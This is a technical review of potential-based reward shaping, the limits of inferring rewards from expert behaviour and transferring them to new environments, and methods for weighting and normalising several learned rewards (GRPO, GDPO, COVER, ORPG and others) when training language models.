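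The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on its first step and loses the same amount on its second. The terms for later states cancel in the same way, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. This requires the final state to have zero potential if the run ends; if it never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Every policy's expected return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

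The robot's goal is two cells away behind a wall, 12 steps by the shortest route. Using minus the straight-line distance as the whole reward made standing still the best policy. Suppose instead that the true reward is −1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and minus the distance is used only as the potential. Without shaping, walking round the wall returns −7.18 and standing still returns −10. The starting state has a potential of −2, so shaping raises both returns by 2, to −5.18 and −8, and walking is still better by 2.82.

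Bonuses of other forms can change the best policy, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to them. If the robot earns 1 for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for a step away, it can collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth. With minus the distance as the potential, a step from distance 5 to distance 4 adds 1.4 and the step back adds −0.5. After discounting, the round trip adds 0.95, the same as standing still for two steps. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying the reward by a positive number may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

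Shaping can change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that has ordinary rewards but takes its initial Q-values from the potential. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but a bad one slows learning, just as poor initial Q-values would.

### Shaping several objectives

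With several objectives, each component of the reward can have its own potential. If $\boldsymbol\Phi$ is the vector of potentials, the same cancellation gives

$$\mathbf{V}'^{\pi} = \mathbf{V}^{\pi} - \boldsymbol\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping moves all value vectors by the same amount in the same direction. This preserves Pareto dominance, which depends only on the differences between vectors. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* (2017) proves that shaping does not alter the true Pareto front, in the sense that the same policies remain optimal.

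The equation also settles what happens under other rules for choosing a policy. A weighted sum changes by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so its ranking survives as well. A rule that judges each policy by its worst objective can reverse. Suppose the starting state has a potential of 3 on the first objective and 0 on the second:

| Value vector before shaping | Worst objective | Equal-weight average | Value vector after shaping | Worst objective | Equal-weight average |
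|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | (2, 5) | 2 | 3.5 |
| (8, 4) | 4 | 6 | (5, 4) | 4 | 4.5 |

The worst-case rule ranks the first policy higher before shaping and the second higher after it. A policy that met a minimum requirement before shaping may also miss it afterwards. Hypervolume rankings with a fixed reference point can change too, because shifting every value vector has the same effect as moving the reference point the other way. Chebyshev scores stay the same if the ideal point moves along with the value vectors.

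An engineer who chose the potentials can fix all of this by adding $\boldsymbol\Phi(s_0)$ back before applying the rule. If runs begin in different states and the user cares about the utility of each run, the engineer has to use each run's own starting state. This fix is impossible when nobody knows the potential, as is usual for a reward inferred from behaviour.

### Why behaviour fits many rewards

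Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's observed behaviour. This requires a model of how the behaviour depends on the reward. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the expert takes better actions more often. The probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the best return available after the action and $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert prefers good actions.

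Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and an expert at a junction turns left 73% of the time and right 27%. The values of the two actions must then differ by 1, but they could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, which doesn't change the expert's choices, so we cannot infer $\Phi$ from those choices.

Random transitions create another ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two streets with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so the expert behaves identically in both cases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a change in rewards S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. The term also covers transitions that never happen in the training environment, whose rewards can take any value.

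They prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known $\beta$, shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities in the inferred reward. Neither matters as long as the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank all policies identically. An expert who always acts optimally reveals less. For example, if the expert always takes route A, we can't tell whether route B is better than route C.

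Those results assume that the model of the expert is right. If only $\beta$ is wrong, the inferred reward is off by a positive factor, which does not change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error in the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to preserve the full ranking. The inferred reward still has the correct optimal policies if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

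These ambiguities are harmless with one objective but matter with several. Suppose engineers infer a speed reward from one expert and a care reward from another. Each inferred return has its own unknown shift and, if $\beta$ is uncertain, its own unknown scale. Neither affects Pareto dominance in the training environment, but the shifts can reverse a worst-case ranking, as in the table, and the scales change the effective weights in a sum.

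### Rewards that contain the old dynamics

A change of environment makes the ambiguity more serious. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two doors. The left door leads to a customer, where the robot earns 10, and the right door leads to an empty room, where it earns nothing. The run then ends. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the junction is worth 9, the customer's room 10 and the empty room 0. If these values serve as potentials, the shaped rewards are:

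- 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left;
- 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for going right;
- 10 − 10 = 0 in the customer's room and 0 in the empty room.

An algorithm could store this as a function of state and action, "left earns 0 and right earns −9", with nothing for reaching the customer. It would train the robot perfectly in this building. Now the robot moves to a building where the doors lead to the opposite rooms:

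| Action in the new building | Leads to | True return | Return with the stored reward | Return with shaping recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | empty room | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Right | customer | 9 | −9 | 0 |

With the stored reward, the robot goes to the empty room. Shaping that uses the actual next state still ranks the two doors correctly, because the potentials cancel out on any route the robot takes. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that two rewards give the same preferences under all transition probabilities if they differ only by shaping and a positive factor.

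Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem with state–action rewards. Written out for a deterministic environment in which action $a$ leads from $s$ to $T(s,a)$, such a reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi\big(T(s,a)\big) - \Phi(s)$$

The old environment's map, $T$, is now part of the reward. In Skalse and Abate's terms, the algorithm has shaped the reward and then redistributed it. The behaviour in the first building never included going left into the empty room, so it gave no information about how to reward that move.

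Changing the discount factor breaks the cancellation even if the algorithm keeps track of the next state. Suppose a robot can go straight to its destination for a reward of 10, or make a detour that pays 13 on the first step and nothing on the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of 100 at the detour's halfway point changes its rewards to 103 and −100, but the detour is still worth 103 − 90 = 13. If the robot later uses the same rewards with $\gamma = 0.95$, the detour is worth only 103 − 95 = 8, so the robot goes straight. The error is the difference between the discount factors times the potential, so a large enough potential can outweigh everything else in the reward. An engineer who has only the inferred rewards can't recompute the shaping with the new factor, because that requires knowing the potential.

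### AIRL and state-only rewards

To fix this, Fu and colleagues make the reward depend only on the current state. The reward for being at the junction is then the same whether the agent goes left or right, so it cannot encode where the doors lead.

Their theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the inferred reward also depends only on the state and explains the expert's behaviour in the training environment, and that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The two rooms are linked because the junction leads to both. A state-only reward can contain a hidden potential only if linked states have the same potential, so when all states are linked, the potential is a constant. The inferred reward then equals the true reward plus a constant and is valid under any dynamics.

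Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) puts this into practice with two networks, $g$ for the reward and $h$ for the potential:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

1. The current policy generates some runs.
2. A classifier built from $f$ learns to distinguish these runs from the expert's.
3. The policy trains on a reward that is higher when the classifier takes its behaviour for the expert's.
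4. The steps repeat until the classifier can no longer tell the runs apart. The engineer then keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

In 2017, Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under new transition probabilities. A policy trained on a state–action reward did only slightly better than random.

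In a maze test, the agent had to go left around a wall during training and right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The state–action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

Fu and colleagues also tested transfer on a four-legged robot, the Ant. After inferring a reward from an expert that ran forwards, they shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only AIRL reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. Its average score over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. The alternatives did not move forward. GAN-GCL, an earlier inverse method, scored −44.8 with a state–action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one. It also performed badly on the unmodified robot, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer. A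 policy that imitated the expert and received no further training scored −58.8.

Restricting the learned reward to states can reduce performance. On an unchanged HalfCheetah robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state–action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. For example, if the true reward penalises effort, it depends on the action, and a state-only reward can capture the penalty only indirectly.

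### Weaker results under changed gravity

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) found much weaker transfer. They inferred rewards for four simulated robots under normal gravity and trained new policies under a range of other gravities. After each policy update, they checked whether the inferred and true rewards agreed on whether the policy had improved. Random guessing would produce agreement about half the time. AIRL's state-only reward agreed in 29% to 61% of updates, depending on the robot, and its state–action reward in 24% to 53%.

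They blame forgetting as well as hidden dynamics. By the end of training, the classifier has long been comparing the expert with a nearly expert policy, and it may no longer recognise bad behaviour. In one HalfCheetah experiment with a related method, classifiers from late in training gave poor runs higher rewards than good ones. A new policy behaves badly at first, so it needs the rewards for bad behaviour to be reliable.

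Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, averages the rewards from classifiers saved throughout training. It also compresses states and actions so that a network can predict as little as possible about the next state from the compressed form. DARL's reward agreed with the true one in 91% to 94% of updates. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AIRL, because Luo and colleagues took each rival's reward from its final classifier, and AIRL's classifier includes the potential that Fu and colleagues discard. DARL is also sensitive to how strongly it compresses, since too much compression removes information needed to compute the reward.

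### States that the expert never visited

Even in an unchanged environment, an inferred reward may give little guidance away from the demonstrations. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several methods four short demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a plane. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the four paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave no guidance to an agent that started between the paths.

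BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces:

1. The agent explores and updates its policy to increase the current reward.
2. The algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the states that the expert visited.
3. It works backwards through the policy update to find how a small change in the reward would have brought the actions closer together, and makes that change.

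Because the agent explores during the first step, the reward must also be useful outside the demonstrations. On the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose towards the centre from every side.

Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the earlier ones. After 5 million steps, the average squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, though AIRL's result varied widely across the three runs. With three times as much training, AIRL's average fell to 0.08, so its reward did peak near the goal but mainly lacked a slope leading there.

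A harder experiment used a robot arm. The demonstrations covered goals in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the hardest test used a cube with sides of 0.55 metres, about 21 times the volume. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward reached 76% of the goals, compared with 34% for those trained on AIRL's. BC-IRL's original policy reached 48% without more training, so the reward transferred better than the policy. AIRL's original policy reached 38%, slightly more than a new policy trained on its reward. These tests changed only the starting positions and goals, so they provide no evidence that BC-IRL's rewards would still work if the dynamics changed.

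### Why one environment cannot guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate prove that no amount of behaviour from one environment can guarantee a reward that works in another. The argument has four premises:

1. The true reward may be any function of the state, the action and the next state.
2. The expert's behaviour depends on the reward only through its average over possible next states. This holds for Boltzmann-rational experts, optimal experts and experts who balance reward against randomness.
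3. The new environment has different transition probabilities for at least one action in one state.
4. A guarantee has to cover every reward that fits the behaviour.

Some rewards that fit the behaviour equally well therefore have different optimal policies in the new environment. Skalse and Abate strengthen this result using a measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. For any expert behaviour, two rewards that fit it can differ as much as the measure allows, with one ranking policies in almost the opposite order to the other.

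Their example is a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. One reward that fits an expert who prefers going right gives 1 for all three moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. The rewards for moving left have the opposite signs. On a grid without slipping, the agent always moves straight, so an agent trained on the second reward goes left.

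Even a very small change in the environment can lead to an error of any size, because the first premise sets no limit on rewards. Suppose an action leads to either of two streets with equal probability, and a candidate reward adds 1,000 on one street and subtracts 1,000 on the other. On average, these cancel. If the probabilities change to 51% and 49%, the action's expected reward rises or falls by 20, and larger additions and subtractions would produce a larger error.

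Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for discounting. The rewards that fit the expert's behaviour can again be as far apart as possible if that behaviour does not reveal shaping, the new discount factor differs from the old one, and the agent's actions affect where it goes in at least one state.

The proofs are hard to fault, so the practical question is which premises an engineer can drop. Fu and colleagues drop the first premise by assuming a state-only reward. The fourth premise is also very demanding. An algorithm biased towards simple rewards would never choose one with 1,000 on one street and −1,000 on the other, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such a bias could make the inferred reward accurate with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple. The theorems therefore rule out guaranteed transfer, but transfer could still usually work.

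### What a second expert adds

Another way to narrow down the reward is to watch experts with the same reward in different environments. In the building with two doors, "left earns 0 and right earns −9" is consistent with an expert turning left, but not with a second expert turning right when the rooms are swapped. Cao and others (2021) and Rolland and others (2022) showed that observing two such experts can determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way and the engineer knows both policies exactly.

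*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the earlier condition can fail badly when the number of demonstrations is finite. In its example, an agent earns a reward in state 1 but not in state 0. The expert's actions have no effect on where it goes in one training environment and a tiny effect in the other. The two environments satisfy the earlier condition, but both experts choose almost at random because their choices hardly matter, so the opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward tends to leave state 1 whenever it can.

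Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that its expert cannot reveal, and the angle $\theta$ between these sets (technically their second principal angle) is zero if some hidden error other than a constant is common to both. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, a policy trained on that reward in any new environment falls short of the true optimum by at most

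$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $c$ depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times worse.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a guarantee for a single expert, as long as the new environment is close enough to the old one. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because they limit the size of rewards, which rules out a hidden reward of 1,000 on one street. They also consider only rewards that depend on the state and action. If the true reward also depends on where an action leads, two experts may not be enough. Two experts reveal at most two different averages of the reward over an action's possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, a new environment can give the outcomes probabilities for which those two averages don't determine the average reward.

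The theorem also requires the experts to choose with some randomness. The bound gets worse as they become more deterministic, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect such guarantees to be difficult to prove without any randomness. For the most common kind of randomness, the bound includes a factor of $e^{2R/((1-\gamma)\tau)}$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $\tau$ is the weight on randomness. With $R$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is about 485 million, so the bound is useful only if the experts are almost perfectly optimal under the inferred reward. But the bound covers the worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller.

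Their small experiment supports the direction of the theory's prediction. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and the algorithm inferred a reward from between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations by each. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the inferred reward worked better in a south wind and on a grid where the actions had swapped meanings.

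The video-based reward models of 2026 learn from labels and comparisons, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. Training on many robots and scenes probably helps them for much the same reason that a second expert helps, because a reward that relies on one robot's way of moving will fit the others badly. Despite this variety, even RoboReward's best model was much less accurate on some robots than on others.

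## Adding several learned rewards when training language models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. Developers want answers that are helpful, safe, correct and short. A program can check a mathematical result or count words, but scoring helpfulness and safety usually requires a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers, or another language model acting as a judge. Developers then usually add the scores with fixed weights, as *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes.

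Training then raises the weighted sum $s$, often with a penalty for moving far from the starting model $\pi_0$. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy for a prompt $x$ gives each answer $y$ a probability of

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,s(x,y)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, so the size of a reward difference matters as well as its sign.

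### What one point of reward measures

In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of comparisons, raters pick the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this model from a more general one by fixing the amount of noise in the judgements at one, which sets the unit of reward. A difference in reward measures how predictably raters prefer one answer, which may have little to do with how much the difference between the answers matters.

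Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Raters would prefer the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the two corrections earn nearly the same reward. In another example, one model makes small improvements on two prompts, worth 0.2 each, and another fixes a medical error worth 100. The first model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the best available model from such comparisons alone, because the same choices are consistent with different models being best.

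The problem gets worse when a developer adds two rewards. Suppose raters find a detailed answer more helpful than a cautious one 82% of the time, and the cautious answer safer 73% of the time. The developer then gives the safety raters clearer instructions, and they now pick the cautious answer 88% of the time. This doubles the difference in safety reward:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety before | Sum before | Safety after | Sum after |
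|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The sum favours the detailed answer before the change and the cautious one after it, although neither answer has become more or less dangerous. Equal weights on two learned rewards therefore do not make the objectives equally important. If the starting model gives both answers the same probability, training at $\beta = 1$ gives the detailed answer a probability of 62% before the change and 38% after it.

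The zero point is arbitrary too, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that it can differ from prompt to prompt. This does no harm in a weighted sum, since the scores of all answers to a prompt shift by the same amount. But it can change the result of a rule based on the worst score, as unknown potentials did in the previous section.

### Asking how much it matters

Whitfill and Slocum collected the missing information by asking five labellers how much they would pay to improve an answer, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than asking for a choice. For example, the labelled value was 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer, and 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

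A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. That test favours the first model, because nothing in the second model's training tied its rewards to units of money. The labellers also never had to pay. Still, the amounts contain information about importance that a simple choice cannot. *ResponseRank* (2025) looks for similar information in raters' response times. It recovered differences in utility better than the Bradley–Terry model, though its advantage shrank as response times became noisier.

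Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead changed what the sum means. They call an answer good on an objective if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer, and score it by the logarithm of the probability that it is good on every objective:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

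Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on safety, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. After subtracting the reference's rewards, each answer's raw rewards add up to about 4.4. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of beating the reference on both objectives is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. Subtracting the reference also removes the arbitrary zero point of each learned reward, but the developer still has to choose the references. Wang and colleagues used a polite refusal for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, a reward higher than 85% of the starting model's answers received.

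### GRPO normalises the total

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain, earlier methods used a second network to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. Each answer $j$ gets a total reward $R_j$, usually the weighted sum.
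3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

4. The model becomes more likely to write the answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the others, within a limit on the size of each change.

Doubling all the rewards has no effect, because the division in GRPO's normalisation step cancels it. But GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so the balance changes if only the safety reward is doubled. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that rewards with high variance can therefore dominate the total even when the developer gives the others substantial weight.

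The division can also give a reward a large effect when it was meant to have a small one. Suppose a group has two correct answers, and a small length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.99 and 0.98. Their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71, the same as if one answer were correct and the other wrong. *Learning When to Think* (2026) drops the division for this reason. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a reward at every step to train language-model agents. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference to the size of the updates, and all three runs collapsed.

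### GDPO normalises each reward

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify another loss of information. Take two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. The worse answer fails both tests, and the better one passes either one test or both:

| Better answer passes | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both tests | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

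GRPO favours the better answer in both cases, but it gives a win on two objectives no more influence than a win on one. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalises the results again over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the size of the updates stable and preserves the difference between the two rows.

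Another of Liu and colleagues' examples is less convincing. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to preserve the difference between the answers, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero for every answer.

GDPO does remove the arbitrary unit, since doubling every safety score also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the advantages unchanged. But dividing by the standard deviation gives reward $k$ an effective weight of $w_k/\text{std}(r_k)$, which changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the rewards have equal weights, 8 of 16 answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one to exceed the length limit. The correctness scores have a standard deviation of 0.52 and the length scores 0.25, so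 length has about twice the effective weight of correctness. The long correct answer gets an advantage of 0.97 − 3.75 = −2.78 before the final normalisation, while each short wrong answer gets −0.97 + 0.25 = −0.72. GRPO with equal weights would give these answers the same advantage, since each passes one test. A developer who cares mainly about correctness may not want the long correct answer to rank below the short wrong ones.

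In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. Averaged over five runs of a small model learning to call software tools, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs had the right format, against 76.3%. Dropping the division by the standard deviation instead left none in the right format. Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematical problems within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

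| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but all three still lost some accuracy as their answers got shorter. Changing the reward weights gave little control over this tradeoff. When Liu and colleagues cut the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 on the 7B model, the share of long answers hardly changed, probably because the length reward is much easier to earn. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and GDPO then reached 57.7% on AIME, with 12.3% of answers over the length limit.

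*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports less success with GDPO. None of its four attempts with variants of the method beat a baseline that made the other rewards depend on correctness. According to the logs, diluted correctness signals caused two of the failures, but another attempt ran out of memory, so the four attempts are weak evidence against the method itself.

### When one objective falls as another rises

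Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied how often training improves some objectives at the expense of others. They define interference as an objective falling from its peak by more than the noise level and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. They tested nine ways of combining objectives, including weighted sums and smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, on nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

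On mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and the affected objective was always accuracy. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two small Qwen2.5 models. The newer Qwen3-1.7B mostly improved on all three objectives under the same procedure. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, again almost all on the Qwen2.5 models.

In a summarisation task, weighting the rewards equally shortened the summaries from 44 tokens to about four. Their faithfulness to the source rose, because such short summaries have little room for false statements, but their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

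To check whether training was simply unstable, Lu and Jiang rewarded a Qwen2.5 model for accuracy alone. Its accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak and ended at 0.535. With all three rewards, accuracy fell by 0.141 and ended at 0.359, so most of that drop came from training on the objectives together.

Their explanation starts from the effect of one small update, which multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The average of reward $r_m$ then changes by approximately

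$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

averaged over prompts. An objective improves if the answers with a high total also tend to score well on it. Suppose the model writes two answers equally often. One is correct but long and unclear, with rewards of (1, 0, 0) for correctness, conciseness and clarity, and the other is wrong but short and clear, with (0, 1, 1). The covariance between correctness and the total is

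$$\text{Var}(\text{correct}) + \text{Cov}(\text{correct},\text{concise}) + \text{Cov}(\text{correct},\text{clear}) = 0.25 - 0.25 - 0.25 = -0.25$$

With a step size of 0.1, accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.475 while the average total rises from 1.5 to 1.525.

The covariance explained some of the declines. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total reward on 42% of prompts and ended about 0.04 below its starting value, while compliance with constraints gained 0.19. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak with almost no negative covariances, as did coverage in the summaries. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the formula describes a single update and cannot predict where training ends. They suggest that models also differ in how easily training can reach the best answers, which might explain why the declines were larger for Qwen2.5 than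 for Qwen3.

Their remedy, COVER, monitors the covariance between each reward and the strength of the update. When it falls below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. The table shows results on the mathematics problems for a small Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three runs:

| Target for accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
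| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

Targets of 0.20 and above were unreachable, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. With a target of 0.40, accuracy had 74% of the total weight by the end, and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. This looks more like a change of priorities than a better way to pursue the original ones. Accuracy and conciseness add up to 1.317 with equal weights and 1.294 with COVER, so a developer who valued them equally would have gained nothing. COVER also failed to prevent the collapse in summary coverage, and it worked unreliably on a 7-billion-parameter model.

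### Changing weights or gradients during training

Other methods use simpler signals than the covariance that COVER responds to. SA-MRPO, introduced in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shifts effort towards objectives with the most room for improvement. It normalises each reward as GDPO does, then multiplies that reward's weight by $(1-s_k)^{\kappa}$, where $s_k$ is the reward's batch average on a scale from its minimum to its maximum, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

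Suppose format scores average 0.95 and correctness scores average 0.40. With equal starting weights and $\kappa = 1$, the weights become 0.05 and 0.60. An answer with an advantage of 2 on format and −1 on correctness would total 1 under GDPO, but it totals −0.5 with these weights, so training discourages it. SA-MRPO improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with one training run per configuration.

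SA-MRPO does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The paper proves only under what conditions the adjustment reverses the sign of an answer's advantage. The method also assumes that the model can improve wherever there is room for improvement. If the remaining problems are beyond the model's ability, correctness keeps a large weight without improving. SPARD uses nearly the opposite signal, giving more weight to the scores that are rising most reliably. Zhi and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SPARD averaged 50.0 over seven benchmarks, compared with 48.5 for equal fixed weights, though SPARD also changes the weights on the training data.

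Gradient methods work one stage later. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate gradient for each of two rewards, as PA2D-MORL does for robots. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, ORPG reduces the extra influence of the longer one. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting parts, and the developer can choose to protect one objective.

If the gradients in the PA2D-MORL example are instead for correctness, (2, 0), and brevity, (−1, 1), their plain sum leaves brevity unchanged. If correctness has priority, ORPG removes the part of the brevity gradient that opposes it, leaving (0, 1), and the update is (2, 1). This improves correctness as fast as its own gradient would, but it makes brevity slightly worse. If neither objective has priority, ORPG adjusts both gradients and the update is (1, 2), which improves both objectives.

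These guarantees hold only for a very small step in that direction. The optimiser's adjustments and the penalty for moving away from the starting model come afterwards and can change the result. Fang and colleagues also prove that the update for compatible gradients is the unique best compromise between the plain sum and a more balanced one, but this does not establish how good the final model will be.

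They trained Qwen3-4B on helpfulness and safety, with three runs for each method:

| Method | Usefulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| ORPG without balancing compatible gradients | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| ORPG without resolving conflicts | 5.563 | 6.859 |

Most of ORPG's gain came from balancing gradients that already agreed. It had to resolve a conflict in only 6.5% of updates on average. On mathematics problems, ORPG raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over the starting model, to 66.7%, and shortened answers by 19%. GRPO, GDPO and a related method all ended near 60%, but with much shorter answers. ORPG also compared lengths only among correct answers, which may explain part of its lead.

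*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (RACO; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains directly on comparisons without fitting a reward model. It starts from the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients and adds a correction for conflicts, but limits each objective's share of the correction to the weight that the user gave it. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the losses are smooth and the steps are small enough, any point to which training converges is a critical point of the weighted loss (its gradient is zero there) and is Pareto-critical, meaning that no direction slopes downhill for every objective's loss at once.

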